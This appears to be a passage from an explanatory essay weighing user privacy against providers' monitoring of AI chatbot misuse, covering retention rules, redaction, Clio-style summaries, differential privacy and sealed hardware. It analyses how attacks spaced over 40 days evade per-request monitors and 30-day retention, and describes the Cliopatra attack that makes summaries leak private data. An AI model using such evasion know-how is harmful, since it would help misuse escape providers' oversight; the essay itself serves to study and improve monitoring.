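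It is also unclear how far back the software looks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic had not said how long a period it analyses, which matters if an attacker spaces out requests. In November Jon Turow, who heads Anthropic's safeguards for these models, told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans. He could have meant scans that take 15 minutes and cover a whole month, which could find a slow attack, or scans that cover only 15 minutes of traffic, which could not.

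By December 2026 the system was in use only as a public beta, which had opened to eligible organisations on 23 November. It was available through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it in private. According to Exame, it covers requests sent through Anthropic's main programming interface but does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch jobs or agents that Anthropic hosts.

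While customers waited, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ordinary zero data retention. For almost three months, it offered some businesses the models without storing the text it had called necessary in June. It may have trusted those businesses more than others, or decided that losing them would be worse than the added risk. The September announcement gives no detection rate or false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the original rule's protection the new system preserves.

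### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which examines related exchanges together while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text to appeal OpenAI's decision, so a business may have to give up some privacy to correct a mistake.

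OpenAI tested the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider release in September. By late November, OpenAI listed the system among its options for businesses. The terms also allow OpenAI to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It can then store their text in encrypted logs on its own servers, without human review unless the law requires it. If reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse, it can also have people read whatever its classifiers flag. This resembles Anthropic's June rule, except that OpenAI applies it to selected customers and keeps only flagged text.

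| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | What the provider's staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Flagged conversations, if they are approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, for 30 days | Alerts without text |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Type and severity of alerts |
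| OpenAI, Private Retention | On OpenAI's servers, encrypted | No text, unless the law requires review |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | On OpenAI's servers, if flagged | Flagged text |

OpenAI stores some data even for customers with zero data retention. It keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them. Some features also need storage to work. Uploaded files, for example, stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. When a customer runs a long request in the background, OpenAI stores the response for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it.

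According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its machines process them.

### Keeping scores or flagged text

A provider that wants to store less can check each exchange in real time and save only the account, the time, the type of misuse suspected and a score. These records, like the safety scores Anthropic stores, reveal little about the user, but nobody can verify a score without the text. Staff who discover a new kind of misuse also can't search past prompts for examples.

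Storing an embedding with each score would let software find near-copies of a prompt without keeping its words. But in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. A provider would therefore have to protect stored embeddings almost as carefully as the prompts themselves.

Another compromise is to delete most text quickly and keep flagged text longer so that reviewers can check the flags. But attacks that the filter missed are also deleted quickly, and those are the ones the provider could learn most from.

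Encrypting stored prompts with a key held by the customer protects them from a thief who copies the files and from curious employees of the provider. The monitoring software still has to decrypt a prompt to assess it, so anyone who took control of that software could read the prompts it decrypts. The customer can also stop the monitoring by withdrawing the key. This control reassures honest businesses, but a customer misusing the chatbot could use it to avoid detection.

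### Removing personal details first

A provider can also run a program that removes personal details from each exchange before storing it, so that investigators can still read the rest. Without the tenant's name, address and phone number, her boiler letter becomes a fairly ordinary complaint, while a request for help with a toxin remains recognisable.

Small error rates add up here. If a program finds 90% of personal details and a conversation contains five, the chance that it removes all of them is only

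0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Detectors missed many private details in WildChat, and even if they had removed every name, her colleagues could still have recognized the nurse on the children's ward.

Removing details can also destroy evidence. If two accounts use the same stolen password, a program that blanks out passwords erases the link between them. The program could preserve the link by replacing the password with the same code every time it appears.

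Redacting a log after the model has answered doesn't affect the answer. Redacting or disguising the prompt beforehand also protects the user from the provider, but can make the answer worse. *PAPILLON* (2025) describes a test in which a small model on the user's side rewrote prompts before sending them to a larger commercial model. Answers remained good for 85.5% of the prompts, and 7.5% of the private details still reached the larger model. Disguising prompts also makes misuse harder to detect, because the provider's filters can check only the disguised version.

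### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic's Clio lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading their chats (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then converts the summaries to embeddings and groups similar ones. A model writes a title and description for each group, again leaving out private information. The system discards groups that include too few people, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for personal details. Analysts see descriptions such as "help with job applications", arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones.

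In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio reproduced the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. It has also exposed misuse, in one case by finding a group of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. Anthropic removed the accounts, so it must have been able to trace the group back to them. Analysts who use Clio for safety work therefore see data that is less anonymous than the data used for statistics.

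Clio works best when many accounts do the same thing. A careful attacker who asks about chemistry on Monday and shipping on Thursday might be missed, because each question would be grouped with many innocent ones. For cybersecurity, Anthropic also analyses summaries account by account, as mentioned in the first section, which should be much better at finding such a person. But a month of summaries of one person's questions can reveal nearly as much as the questions themselves.

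Clio's privacy protections also depend on models following instructions, which an attacker can interfere with. In *Cliopatra* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz added their own chats to a Clio-style system to make its summaries reveal what someone else had written, even though every step is supposed to remove private details. Knowing only a target's basic demographics and one symptom, they extracted the target's medical history in 39% of cases. The medical chats were artificial, and a real attacker would also need to see the system's output, which Anthropic mostly keeps private.

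Clio also needs stored conversations, because its software has to read them to summarise them. It therefore reduces what analysts see more than what the company holds.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. Let D and D′ be two collections of chats that differ only in one user's conversations, and let M be a method that computes a result with some random noise. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

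Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means the results look almost the same whatever that user wrote. For example, to count the users who asked about a certain toxin, a provider can find the true number and add random noise that typically changes it by about 1/ε.

The same guarantee prevents the provider from catching an individual. Suppose S is the event that the system raises an alarm about a particular account, and that this happens 0.1% of the time if the account's owner is innocent. With ε = 1, the chance of an alarm if the owner is an attacker is at most

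e¹ × 0.1% ≈ 0.27%.

Better software cannot raise that limit. At ε = 5 the limit rises to about 15%, but the guarantee then gives innocent users little protection too.

A large group would still show up in the counts. If the 3,300 accounts in the earlier example all asked about the same toxin, the count would rise by 3,300, while noise with ε = 1 would shift it by more than ten in fewer than 1 in 20,000 counts. The provider would notice the rise without learning which accounts caused it. *Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to Clio-style summaries. Such summaries are suited to studying how people use chatbots or giving early warning that a new kind of misuse is spreading, but a provider would need other records to ban anyone.

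### Sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in an area of memory that is encrypted and inaccessible to the rest of the machine and to the people who operate it. A provider could put its monitoring software there. When the software starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it has approved. Engineers call this check remote attestation. The customer's system releases the key that decrypts the prompts only if both the signature and the fingerprint pass. The software then reads the prompts, sends an alert if necessary and reveals nothing else.

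Attestation lets a customer check which program receives its prompts, rather than rely on the provider's promise that no employee will read them, as it must with an ordinary server. The customer still has to trust the maker of the chip and understand what the approved program does. If the customer approved a program without reading its code, that program could send whole prompts in its "alerts" and still pass the fingerprint check.

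In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But it can be broken. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from current Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so most thieves couldn't carry it out, but the company that runs the data centre could.

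In principle, the software can detect as much misuse inside the sealed area as outside it, but reviewers can't read the flagged text, so they can't tell a novelist from a criminal. Engineers also can't use the attacks that got through to retrain the filter. Every update to the monitoring software changes its fingerprint, and a customer who takes a month to approve an update keeps the old filter for that month. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties still to solve.

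### A slow attack over 40 days

Suppose someone splits a harmful project into 40 requests and sends one a day from the same account. Each request looks acceptable on its own. A provider would need the text of all 40 to reconstruct the project, but might need less information to notice the attack.

Consider a provider that keeps only scores. In this invented example, ordinary prompts have an average suspicion score of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the attacker's average 0.10. After one day, the attacker's score is unremarkable, since about 31% of ordinary users would score higher. After 40 days, the attacker's average is above that of a typical user by

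(0.10 − 0.05) / (0.10 / √40) ≈ 3.2 standard deviations.

Only about 0.08% of ordinary accounts, or 800 in a million, would have an average that high. That narrows the search considerably, but without any text the provider can't tell the attacker from the 800 innocent users. In practice there would be more than 800, because the calculation assumes that every innocent user has the same underlying average, whereas the nurse who often asks about overdoses would have a high score every month.

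A provider that keeps all text for 30 days can compare up to 30 of the 40 daily requests at once, which may be enough to recognise the project. But on day 40 it has only the requests from days 11 to 40. If the project is recognisable only from the requests on days 2 and 39 together, the provider will miss it because it never has both. Flagging one conversation would normally preserve only that conversation. To keep all 40 requests, the provider has to open an investigation and stop the deletions by day 30.

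The table assumes that the provider keeps redacted text, or text for sealed hardware, for 60 days.

| What remains | Would the provider notice by day 40? | Could an investigator reconstruct the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after a check of each request | No | No |
| Scores | Perhaps, among hundreds of innocent accounts | No |
| Text for 30 days, flagged text for longer | Probably | About three-quarters of it, or all if deletions stop by day 30 |
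| The same text, in the customer's cloud | Probably, if scans cover the whole month | The same share, but only with the customer's help |
| Redacted text | Probably | Mostly, without names or targets |
| Clio's group summaries | Probably not | No |
| Differentially private counts | No | No |
| Encrypted text read only in sealed hardware | Probably | Only if someone can authorise its release |

Whether misuse can be detected probably depends on the monitoring software as well as the records. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested were poor at flagging split requests before the harm was complete, even when they had the text.

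A provider could also combine two of these methods by using scores to decide whose text to keep. By day 20 the attacker's average is about 2.2 standard deviations above normal, a level that only 1.3% of ordinary accounts exceed. If the provider began storing an account's text once its average reached that level, it would have the attacker's last 20 requests and nothing from almost 99% of its users. It could hire attackers to test whether 20 of the 40 requests would reveal the project. It would also store text from about 13,000 of every million innocent users, again including the nurse.
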